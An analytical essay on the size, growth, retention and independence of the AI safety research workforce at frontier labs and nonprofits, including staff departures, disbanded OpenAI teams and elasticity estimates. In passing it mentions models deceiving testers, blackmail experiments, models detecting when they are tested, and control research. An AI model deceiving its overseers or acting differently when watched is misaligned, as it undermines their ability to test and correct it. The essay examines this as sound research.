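Moves between labs get the most publicity but are the least informative about the safety workforce. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes leading researchers jumping from one lab to another despite enormous pay and computing resources. Nolan's *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic was gaining the most from such moves, but it covered engineers in general. When a safety researcher changes labs, as Leike did, the safety workforce grows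 only if the old lab hires someone new to the field.

The pay gap makes it likely that labs hire some people away from other safety employers, but it can't show whether those employers replace them. Nonprofits and institutes could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how many researchers left each year, what kind of employer they joined and whether their replacements were new to safety research.

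### What researchers can do inside a lab

In the hypothetical case, the workforce gained 70 people, but organisations outside the lab lost 30. That is a good result if researchers can do much more inside the lab, but less so if the field mainly needs independent researchers.

Access to models is a weaker argument for joining a lab than it used to be. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* offers recruits ample compute and access to several frontier models before release. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model. However, the institute's researchers don't get information about how the top models are trained. If a model deceives its testers, a lab employee might be able to repeat one stage of training with different data to see whether the deception goes away, but an outside tester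 can only examine the finished model.

Employees may also be able to influence decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response. A company has to take such a letter seriously because it needs the people who signed it. But recent incidents had also alarmed the labs, so it's hard to say how much difference the letter made. The letter also came from employees in general, so it doesn't show that a safety team alone could have achieved the same result.

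The third advantage is that employees can apply research to systems people already use. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued companies for their talent and their data from large-scale deployment, though some doubted that the companies' research was rigorous and neutral. One suggested companies should become "more academic" if they want their work to be rigorous.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

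Carlsmith set out the arguments on both sides in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic to work on Claude's model spec, which describes how the model should behave. He thought this job might be the best way for him to help, but he was not sure.

Carlsmith first considered the objection to the job that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their spec, in which case a better spec won't help much. He gave this some weight, but thought a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The spec might also matter in less clear-cut cases, and in preventing people from using AI to seize power.

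He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought no developer had an adequate plan for building AI much smarter than people. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to try to build it.

Carlsmith nevertheless thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A company at the frontier can share credible evidence of danger, set an example for testing and support regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since some might be at nonprofits and others making OpenAI's models more capable. He was also wary of arguments for Anthropic that relied on it doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

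He thought his decision depended on more than whether the company was good for the world. As a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing. But someone's own work can push in a better direction, and he believed that some people he knew at more harmful institutions were right to be there.

Some people think restraining AI development should be the priority and is easier to do from outside the labs. Carlsmith supported restraint, but he thought somebody also had to work out how to make the systems safe, since much of the point of a pause would be to allow time for that work. Labs can also contribute to restraint by revealing dangers that justify it.

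He had a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. They may start to think alike, become reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field too dependent on it. He accepted making this worse because he thought his particular work was better suited to Anthropic than to anywhere else. That argument is reasonable for one person, but if hundreds of people each act on it, the concentration continues.

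### Independence and credibility

Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke for himself, though he planned to keep the company's communications staff informed. He still worried about social pressure, a lack of time and how readers would treat his opinions once he worked for an AI company.

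Equity creates a more direct conflict of interest. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked why someone who might have to judge Claude unsafe should own shares that would lose value as a result. An Anthropic employee replied that his own shares had very little effect on his judgement, and another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He planned to take the equity, partly to donate and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider later.

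Ian Hogarth, who cofounded UK AISI, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The Star reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, could soon be valued at $900 billion. Few safety researchers would give up such a gain, so an employer that barred them from holding equity would probably need to pay them more cash instead.

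Some of this money may return to the field. The Anthropic employee said that relatively early staff can donate up to half of their equity with a three-to-one match, and later staff up to a quarter with a one-to-one match. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for Anthropic could eventually pay for several successors. They would count toward the net addition if they were new to safety and nobody else would have funded them. But nonprofits that relied on such gifts would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which would make them less independent as critics.

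*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes a broader case against working at labs. Managers can move safety researchers onto work they never agreed to do, and those who refuse may lose their jobs. Working long hours with colleagues who depend on the same company can also affect researchers' judgement. Under the essay, a reader asked 80,000 Hours whether recommending lab jobs made the labs seem more ethical, because people associate the careers nonprofit with doing good.

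Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic, but people who hear only that a well-known AI risk researcher has joined the company may assume he trusts it more than he does. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* described a similar problem with research, where people assume the labs must be right because they have the best scientists.

When researchers move to labs, some subjects may also get less attention, even though the total number of safety researchers stays the same. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes that corporate research focuses more on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. A researcher who joins a lab may therefore change subjects.

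### Whether safety researchers sped up AI

Dual-use research can also bring dangerous systems closer. It can make models easier to sell, as RLHF did, and it may give engineers the idea of building a capability that a safety team was only studying. Carlsmith thought parts of the safety community had been too careful about this, though he saw arguments on both sides.

If one person's work brings dangerous systems forward by a week, a field of 600 full-time researchers loses 600 weeks of research before those systems arrive, or about eleven and a half years of one person's time. A safety method that saves every researcher a week gains the field the same amount of time.

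#### The example of GPT-3

The main historical dispute is about OpenAI's early language models. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and others published the experiments that introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they used to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Amodei then wanted language models that people could talk to about human values, so he and other safety researchers joined Alec Radford in building larger ones. The result was GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

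In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues published scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers add data, computing power and parameters. A company could now estimate a larger model's gains before paying to train it. GPT-3 followed that year with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Several of the people behind this work later founded Anthropic.

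According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the model immediately. The company began offering outside access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which attracted competitors' attention. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes someone who believes that alignment ideas and the communities around them helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and strongly affected how soon advanced AI would arrive.

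People usually reply that somebody else would soon have done the same. Google had already invented the transformer, the design these models use, and Radford had shown with GPT-1 that the approach worked. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman also wanted larger models, so OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without its safety researchers, though perhaps later.

Other companies were slower. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged his division to combine its computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who asked for more resources. If rivals hesitated this long after seeing GPT-3, they might have taken years to build it themselves. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI sped up the industry, but weaker evidence about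 how responsible the safety researchers were.

Defenders also say that large models made useful safety research possible. That is true of many experiments, including those in which models resorted to blackmail. But scaling may also have brought the dangers forward. If models became worth studying two years earlier and will become dangerous two years earlier, the field has the same amount of time for experiments but fewer researchers to run them. Early scaling helped only if it lengthened the time between those two dates.

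Some people at OpenAI argued that if companies waited until chips were more plentiful, models would improve in a sudden jump and leave little time to react. Critics answer that early success made companies buy more chips, which led manufacturers to produce more. Not waiting could therefore either lengthen or shorten the time to react.

Internal plans from OpenAI and Google for 2018 to 2020 would help settle whether GPT-3 was coming anyway. They might show whether anyone else had scheduled a training run of that size, and what Radford and Sutskever would have built without Amodei's team. A more general test is how long other labs took to make discoveries that one lab had kept secret. One lab's restraint would have gained little time if others usually got there within three months, but it could have gained a lot if they usually took two years.

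To test whether scaling helped safety, researchers could list the methods labs now rely on and find out which ones needed a model as large as GPT-3 to develop. They would also need to estimate how much later those methods would have appeared without one. RLHF would count against the defenders' argument, because its inventors first got it working on a simulated robot three years before GPT-3.

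## Whether researchers stay on safety work

A lab's recruitment figures overstate the growth of its safety team if existing members are leaving. The size of the team next year depends on both:

staff next year = staff this year × retention rate + recruits

The retention rate is the share of this year's staff who are still on the team a year later. A team of 50 that loses 30% of its members a year keeps 35, so it has to recruit 15 people to stay the same size. If it recruits 20, it grows by 10%, to 55, although the lab can announce 20 new safety researchers, which sounds like growth of 40%.

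If the lab keeps recruiting 20 people a year, the team will stop growing at about 67, because 30% of 67 is 20 and departures will then equal hires. If the lab halved the share of staff who leave to 15% a year, the same recruitment could eventually support a team of about 133.

Retention also affects how much research a lab gets for the money it spends on training. If 30% of recruits leave each year, the average recruit stays about 3.3 years (1 ÷ 0.3). Anthropic's fellowship costs very roughly $360,000 per recruit, as estimated earlier, or about $108,000 for each year of work. If 15% leave each year, the average stay doubles and the cost per year of work falls to $54,000.

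A team can also lose experience while its headcount stays steady. If a team of 50 retains 70% of its people each year and replaces those who leave, only about 17 of the original members remain after three years, and the other 33 people have been on the team for less than three years. The team then probably has fewer people who can supervise a fellow.

### Where people go

Losses to a lab aren't necessarily losses to the field. Suppose the 15 people who leave the team of 50 go to these places:

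| Destination | People | Does the safety workforce shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| Another lab's safety team | 6 | No |
| Safety research at an independent body, such as a nonprofit or government institute | 4 | No |
| Capabilities research | 3 | Yes |
| A job outside the field | 2 | Yes |

The lab has lost 30% of its team, but only five of the 50 people, or 10%, have stopped doing safety research.

Many of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 moved to another lab. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee, that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August. Fortune named ten people who had gone, and at least three of them, including Leike and John Schulman, later became potential mentors for Anthropic's fellows. Schulman, a co-founder who had been at OpenAI for almost nine years, said he was moving "to deepen my focus on AI alignment"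 and to return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024), so his departure did not shrink the safety workforce as a whole.

Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

Steven Adler was a safety researcher at OpenAI and later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, an independent body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. His work may still affect what labs do, though he no longer has an employee's access to their models.

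Moves into capabilities research are much harder to see. A researcher who changes teams inside a lab keeps the same employer and has no reason to announce the move. The new work takes similar skills and may even look similar, since a person who has used reinforcement learning to train models to behave well can use the same methods to make them better at programming.

The little evidence available comes from trainees. In 2024, for example, three alumni told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities. But MATS recorded only what alumni were doing at the time, so its study can't show how many had held a safety job first or how many switch each year.

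Some researchers move from capabilities to safety, as several did when OpenAI formed its Superalignment team. A lab's safety teams could lose five researchers to its capabilities teams in a year and gain five from them, so counting moves in only one direction would not show the net change.

### Teams that OpenAI broke up

After disbanding its Superalignment team, OpenAI broke up two more teams with related responsibilities. Most members of those two teams seem to have stayed at the company at first, although reports that a lab has disbanded a safety team often give the impression that its members have left.

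#### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, advising the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared to manage increasingly powerful AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credited this team and the policy research team he had led before it with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model misbehave. The teams also drove the company's first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested it, and published research on regulation and the governance of computing power. Most of this was policy research, although the testing overlapped with technical safety work.

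Pamela Mishkin's group of economists, which had been part of AGI Readiness until shortly before Brundage left, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The company distributed the rest of AGI Readiness among other teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was setting up.

Brundage left OpenAI to do policy research and advocacy at a nonprofit. He wanted to be less biased and to publish more freely, and thought he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what they needed to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he still recommended working at OpenAI to most people who had the chance. He thought independence helped policy research more often than it helped safety and security work.

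After the team's leader resigned, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported his decision to pursue policy research outside industry, NBC DFW reported. The statement doesn't explain why OpenAI broke up the team instead of appointing another leader.

Some of the work continued, since the economists stayed together and Mission Alignment took over some projects. Other work may have ended. A colleague who had worked with Brundage on the governance of AI agents and tests for dangerous capabilities left soon afterwards because they couldn't see a place to continue that kind of work at the company. Brundage also didn't name anyone in his announcement to take over his job of advising the board.

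#### Mission Alignment

The job of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. The Next Web called the team Superalignment's successor, but it is unclear how many of its members did technical safety research.

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's mission alignment team in September 2024, and the company disbanded it about 16 months later. Platformer reported that OpenAI had transferred all seven employees to other teams. A spokesperson couldn't say exactly where they had gone but said they were doing similar work, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI attributed the change to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company.

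Achiam became chief futurist at OpenAI, where his job was to study how the world would change in response to AI. In July 2026, after nearly nine years at the company, he announced that he was leaving. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), summarizing a Wired report, said that no single incident had caused his departure and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

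OpenAI dispersed the Mission Alignment team's staff, and it is uncertain how much of their work survived. Seven people on seven different teams could each continue part of it, but under new managers with other priorities. Any projects the team had inherited from AGI Readiness also needed a new team for the second time in less than a year and a half.

#### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team matters more to a count of safety researchers, because testing models for catastrophic risks is clearly safety research. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head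 of safety.

Both sides agree that different people were now responsible for different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people were still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the reorganisation probably had little immediate effect on the number of safety researchers. Scandinaro, the team's former leader, was to study the possible effects of recursive self-improvement, which is AI making better versions of itself.

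The new arrangement could still make the work worse. Constantin pointed out that no single team was now responsible for considering all the risks together. A model might be slightly dangerous in both biology and hacking, and specialists who each examine one subject could miss what someone could do by combining them. Jain might be able to prevent this if she has enough time for it.

### The resignations of 2026

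In mid-February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for building safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned publicly within about a week, warning of risks. Their departures shrank the companies' safety teams, at least until the companies replaced them. The wider safety workforce shrank only if the researchers did not continue the work elsewhere.

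More of OpenAI's safety leaders left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. It also lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year and probably didn't do technical safety research.

The departures of safety staff from OpenAI do not by themselves show that the company was driving out people who cared about safety. Altman's deputy, the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer also left within about a month, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. One of Axios's sources described the departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. If a company is replacing leaders in every department, some of them will be in safety. To show that safety staff were leaving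 for a different reason, one would need to compare how many of them left with how many people of similar seniority left other departments.

#### Jacob Coxon

The most widely read resignation of the year was by Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, not safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his complaint that "neither company is acting responsibly".

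Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not say it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such powerful systems. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also worried that models could now detect when they were being tested, which makes it harder to learn how they will behave at other times.

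He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

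Hubinger, a safety researcher, stayed in his job, while Coxon, who had been making models more capable, quit. Both acted on what seem to have been similar beliefs about the danger. So alarm among a lab's safety researchers is not, by itself, a sign that many of them are about to leave.

Coxon did not work on safety, so his departure did not shrink the safety workforce, and he would add to it if he later took up safety research. For now he seems to be campaigning. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

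### Pressure from people who stay

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

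The share of employees who joined because of safety could fall even if none of the early employees left. If 90 of a company's first 100 people joined for that reason, and it then hires 900 more, of whom a third have the same motive, the share falls from 90% to 39%. Nolan's report is better evidence for this kind of dilution than for a loss of safety researchers, since it doesn't give the number of people who left or their teams.

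An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The spokesperson defended the company's strategy but didn't say whether safety staff stay as long as they used to.

Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. They may be unrepresentative, but if their opinion spreads among people finishing fellowships, Anthropic could find it harder to replace researchers who leave.

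A researcher who disagrees with a lab can also stay and try to change it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of leading researchers who have repeatedly challenged company strategy, especially at OpenAI. Some of them criticised a pro-AI political group, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Researchers and other employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers on regulation it would previously have resisted. OpenAI recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a bill on independent audits in California.

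These researchers have influence because they would be hard to replace. Competition for the best of them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers. If the investor is right, a lab might change its policy to prevent resignations, and a high retention rate could partly reflect staff getting their way.

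It is less clear that the researchers caused the changes. OpenAI said its policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and how fast capabilities were advancing. Curi's sources also said that executives were adapting to political opposition and to greater scrutiny after safety incidents. Given these other pressures, OpenAI might have supported the bills anyway. The cancelled donation is a more specific example of the researchers' possible influence, but public criticism of the political group could also have led to the cancellation.

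Researchers probably don't share this influence equally, though Curi's account doesn't distinguish safety staff from other elite AI researchers. A lab would be slow to dismiss someone who knows how to train its next model, but a junior safety researcher on a first contract has much less bargaining power. Safety teams may therefore depend on support from colleagues in capabilities research, as when more than 1,000 employees across the labs signed the summer's letter on slowing automated AI development.

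On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi presented the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. A company has to protect information about dangerous models, so the firings alone don't show whether dissent was the real reason. But employees who are unsure what the company will tolerate may become more cautious about speaking up.

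### What a retention rate would require

These reports aren't enough to calculate a departure rate, because they count the people who left but not the total number who could have left. Heidecke and Agarwal both led safety work at OpenAI. Losing the two of them would be a 5% loss if the company had 40 safety researchers, but 0.5% if it had 400.

News stories also overrepresent researchers who leave in protest. Journalists write about a researcher who resigns with a warning about human extinction, but not about one who moves quietly to a product team or stays for a sixth year. Relying on these stories could therefore give the wrong impression of how many researchers leave and why.

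Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left over an unspecified number of months. This is the closest figure to a departure rate in this coverage, but it is one person's estimate for one company. The period included the end of Superalignment and disputes over how much time to spend on testing. Fortune's sources said that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch. If half the team left every year, the average researcher would stay only two years, but there is no good reason to assume that 2024 was typical or that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar losses.

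To measure retention well, a lab would list everyone doing safety research there on a particular date and record what each of them was doing a year later. It would need to report moves into capabilities research separately from moves to safety jobs elsewhere. It would also help to separate scientists, engineers and managers, because engineers may find it easiest to switch to capabilities, while losing a manager who supervises several newcomers could do more damage to training. Comparing the results with the same figures for the lab's other researchers would show whether safety staff leave unusually often.

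One year's figures for a single team would still be imprecise. If each member of a team of 20 has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, three will leave on average, but the number will vary by chance between one and five in about nine years out of ten. The measured retention rate could easily be 95% one year and 75% the next without any change in how people feel about the job. Combining several years, or several labs, would give a more reliable answer.

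Without the labs' help, outsiders could roughly estimate how many researchers stay on safety work by listing everyone who published an alignment paper at a lab in 2023 and checking what they published in 2026. But a researcher who published nothing in 2026 might have moved to secret capabilities work, left the field, or stayed on safety work that the lab keeps confidential. Former colleagues could probably say which, so the study would also need interviews.

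## Whether the safety workforce grows with investment in AI

There is good evidence that the number of safety researchers is rising, but a lab's announcement of a larger safety team doesn't show that safety is keeping pace with spending on more capable models, or that enough people are working on the problem. A lab could double its safety staff while its capabilities budget grows tenfold. Even a lab that always spent a tenth of its research budget on safety could still have no way to control its next model. But a shrinking share might be enough if researchers found a method that kept working on each new model with little extra effort.

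An elasticity measures how fast one quantity grows compared with another. Here it is

elasticity = ln(S₂/S₁) ÷ ln(C₂/C₁)

where S is the number of safety staff, C is investment in capabilities, and 1 and 2 are the start and end of the period. An elasticity of 1 means that staff and investment grow in proportion. At 0, staff numbers don't change however much investment grows, and above 1 they grow faster than investment.

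Suppose a hypothetical lab doubles its safety staff while its investment in capabilities rises eightfold. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the elasticity is one third (ln 2 ÷ ln 8). If the lab initially spent $10 million on safety staff and $100 million on capabilities, and pay stayed the same, it now spends $20 million and $800 million. The lab can truthfully say that it doubled its safety team, even though safety spending fell from 10% to 2.5% of capabilities spending.

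### How many people work on safety

The field analysis counted about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, up from the same analyst's estimate of 300 in 2022. The number of people working on AI policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 to 500 over the same period, which explains why some people put the whole field at 1,100.

For the 2025 count, the analyst used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety at each. The resulting list had 70 organisations, and the 68 still active had 620 technical FTEs.

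This method works best for organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and list their staff. It misses university researchers who study safety without using the label. One reader pointed out that the list also lacked many Chinese groups. The same reader, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the list.

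The figures for the labs look low too. The list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about one in seven of the total. Google DeepMind's AGI safety group had already estimated its own size at 30 to 50 people in mid-2024. If the three labs employed 250 safety researchers rather than 85, the field would have had about 785.

Some errors inflate the count instead. The list includes the staff of organisations that train or house researchers, and some of those staff don't do research. It also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

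#### The growth rate

Doubling in three years means growing by

2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26%

a year. The analyst's own model gives 21%. The 26% depends on just two rounded numbers, from lists the analyst made three years apart. The 21% comes from a curve fitted to every year from 2010 to 2025, so it includes the 2010s, when the field grew slowly.

The analyst's apparent method of reconstructing earlier years may also have lowered the fitted rate. The published list gives each organisation a founding date and a single staff figure. Adding up those figures for the organisations that existed in 2022 gives just over 400 instead of 300, because it counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers as if they already worked there. Growth from that total to 620 would be only about 15% a year. That is probably too slow, because many of these organisations must have grown after 2022. But 26% may be too fast, because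 the later search could have found groups that the earlier one missed.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. Growth of 21 to 26% would give about 750 to 780 people. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had 31 people in the 2025 list and 35 in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. That is 13% growth, but METR is too small to show how the rest of the field changed.

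### Growth outside the dedicated organisations

Safety papers have increased much faster than safety staff. The language-model classification of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences shows 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. That is more than a fifteenfold increase, while the staff count only doubled. Either each safety researcher published nearly eight times as many conference papers, or many of the authors were people not included in the staff count.

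There is some evidence that the staff count missed many authors. The team behind the classification also searched the safety papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. Papers with a known connection therefore rose thirtyfold, while papers without one rose about two hundredfold, from 4 to 804.

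Many of these authors may not do safety research as their main job. A professor might supervise one paper on interpretability and four on making models faster. But if each of the 804 papers had four authors who each spent a quarter of a year on it, that is 804 person-years of work, more than the 620 FTEs in the 2025 staff count. And the 2026 papers come from only two of the three conferences, because the third had not yet taken place.

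If most of the growth comes from outside the labs, counting their recruits and fellows would miss most of it. The labs could still contribute to that growth, because their papers give outsiders problems to work on and their jobs give students a reason to choose the subject. Across all the years, authors from Google DeepMind appeared on 107 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Together, that is at most about a tenth of the safety papers, since some may have authors from more than one of these labs. The labs also publish a lot of research on their own websites, which the classification does not cover.

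The new work is concentrated in interpretability and alignment training, which accounted for 657 and 457 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Only nine papers were on control, which means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Five were on model organisms, such as the Anthropic fellows' blackmail simulations. Overall growth in the field might therefore do little to help a lab find more people who can test controls on its agents.

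#### Can a language model recognise safety research?

The classifier read each paper's title and abstract, which made it possible to sort nearly 56,000 papers but made the results depend on how authors describe their work. Someone who made image classifiers harder to fool in 2019 might have called the work "robustness". In 2026 the same person could present similar work as AI safety, because more readers and funders are now interested in safety. The classifier could then show growth in safety research even if nobody had changed what they were studying.

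The model labelled only nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers, so it mislabelled at most about 0.3% of that year's papers as safety. The error rate could be higher in 2026, when papers on ordinary subjects are more likely to mention alignment or misuse. A good check would be for several people to classify a random sample of papers from each year without knowing the year or the model's answer.

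The search for connections used a fixed list of organisations and checked only the first page and part of the acknowledgements. It could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix, so its count of 150 is a minimum. The 2019 percentage is based on nine papers, so reclassifying one would change it by 11 percentage points. But neither problem can explain the large rise in the number of papers without a known connection.

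### Comparing safety staff with investment

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If the safety workforce was growing by 26% a year, the elasticity was

ln 1.26 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.21

The figure would be 0.17 with the analyst's fitted rate of 21%, and 0.13 with the 15% from the reconstructed list. By either estimate, the safety workforce grew much more slowly than OpenAI's compute.

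Measuring investment in dollars gives a similar result. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute in 2026 at $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. If the safety workforce grew by another 26% in 2026, which nobody has measured, the elasticity would again be 0.21.

At OpenAI's rate of growth, compute would rise 27-fold in three years. To keep up, the safety workforce would have had to grow from 300 people in 2022 to 8,100 in 2025. No training system could have produced that many people so quickly, and it isn't clear that such growth would have been desirable. The number of capabilities researchers didn't grow 27-fold either. Labs now use much more compute per researcher, so the fact that the safety workforce grows much more slowly than compute does not show that labs are neglecting safety in particular.

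Comparing the growth in safety researchers with the growth in capabilities researchers would help show whether safety staffing keeps up with investment in AI. In a hypothetical lab, safety researchers increase from 20 to 40 while capabilities researchers increase from 200 to 600. The elasticity of safety staffing with respect to capabilities staffing is then ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 0.63, and safety researchers fall from 9% of the research staff to 6%. If the lab's compute also grew 27-fold, the elasticity with respect to compute would be 0.21. Safety staffing would lag behind both capabilities staffing and compute, but it would lag much further behind compute.

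OpenAI's figures also include compute used to serve customers, and the safety workforce includes people at universities and nonprofits worldwide. A better calculation would use research spending by all frontier labs. It would probably still give an elasticity well below 1, unless that spending grew far more slowly than OpenAI's compute.

Conference papers give the opposite result. From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold, while all other accepted papers grew by a factor of 2.3. This makes the elasticity about 3.2, so safety's share of published research rose rapidly. That rise and a decline relative to company spending can both be true, because universities can move into a new subject without buying many chips, and labs have good commercial reasons not to publish much of their capabilities research.

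The elasticity against compute could rise in the next few years even if the safety workforce keeps growing at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Their compute has grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as manufacturers expand the supply. If it then grew by 60% a year and the safety workforce still grew by 26%, the elasticity would be about 0.5.

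### Safety's share of research at Anthropic

The safety share is the fraction of a lab's total research that goes to safety, measured in people, money or compute. Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

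The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, which proposes that labs track how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can check a record of how long a chip ran more easily than a manager's opinion of how a researcher spent the week.

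The 6% is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the compute used to answer customers' questions. If research used half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety took 3% of the total. The 6% therefore can't be compared directly with the 1 to 2% of OpenAI's total compute that people close to the Superalignment team said it got. Superalignment was also only one team, while Anthropic's estimate covers safety work across the company.

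One week may not be typical. If a large training run used 40% of the research compute that week and then ended, and nothing replaced it, safety's share would rise from 6% to 10% the next week with no increase in safety experiments. An average over several months would be more useful, especially if it included the training of at least one major model.

Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute. One can't add the two figures to get 18%, because the compute an agent used to run an alignment experiment without much human direction could count in both.

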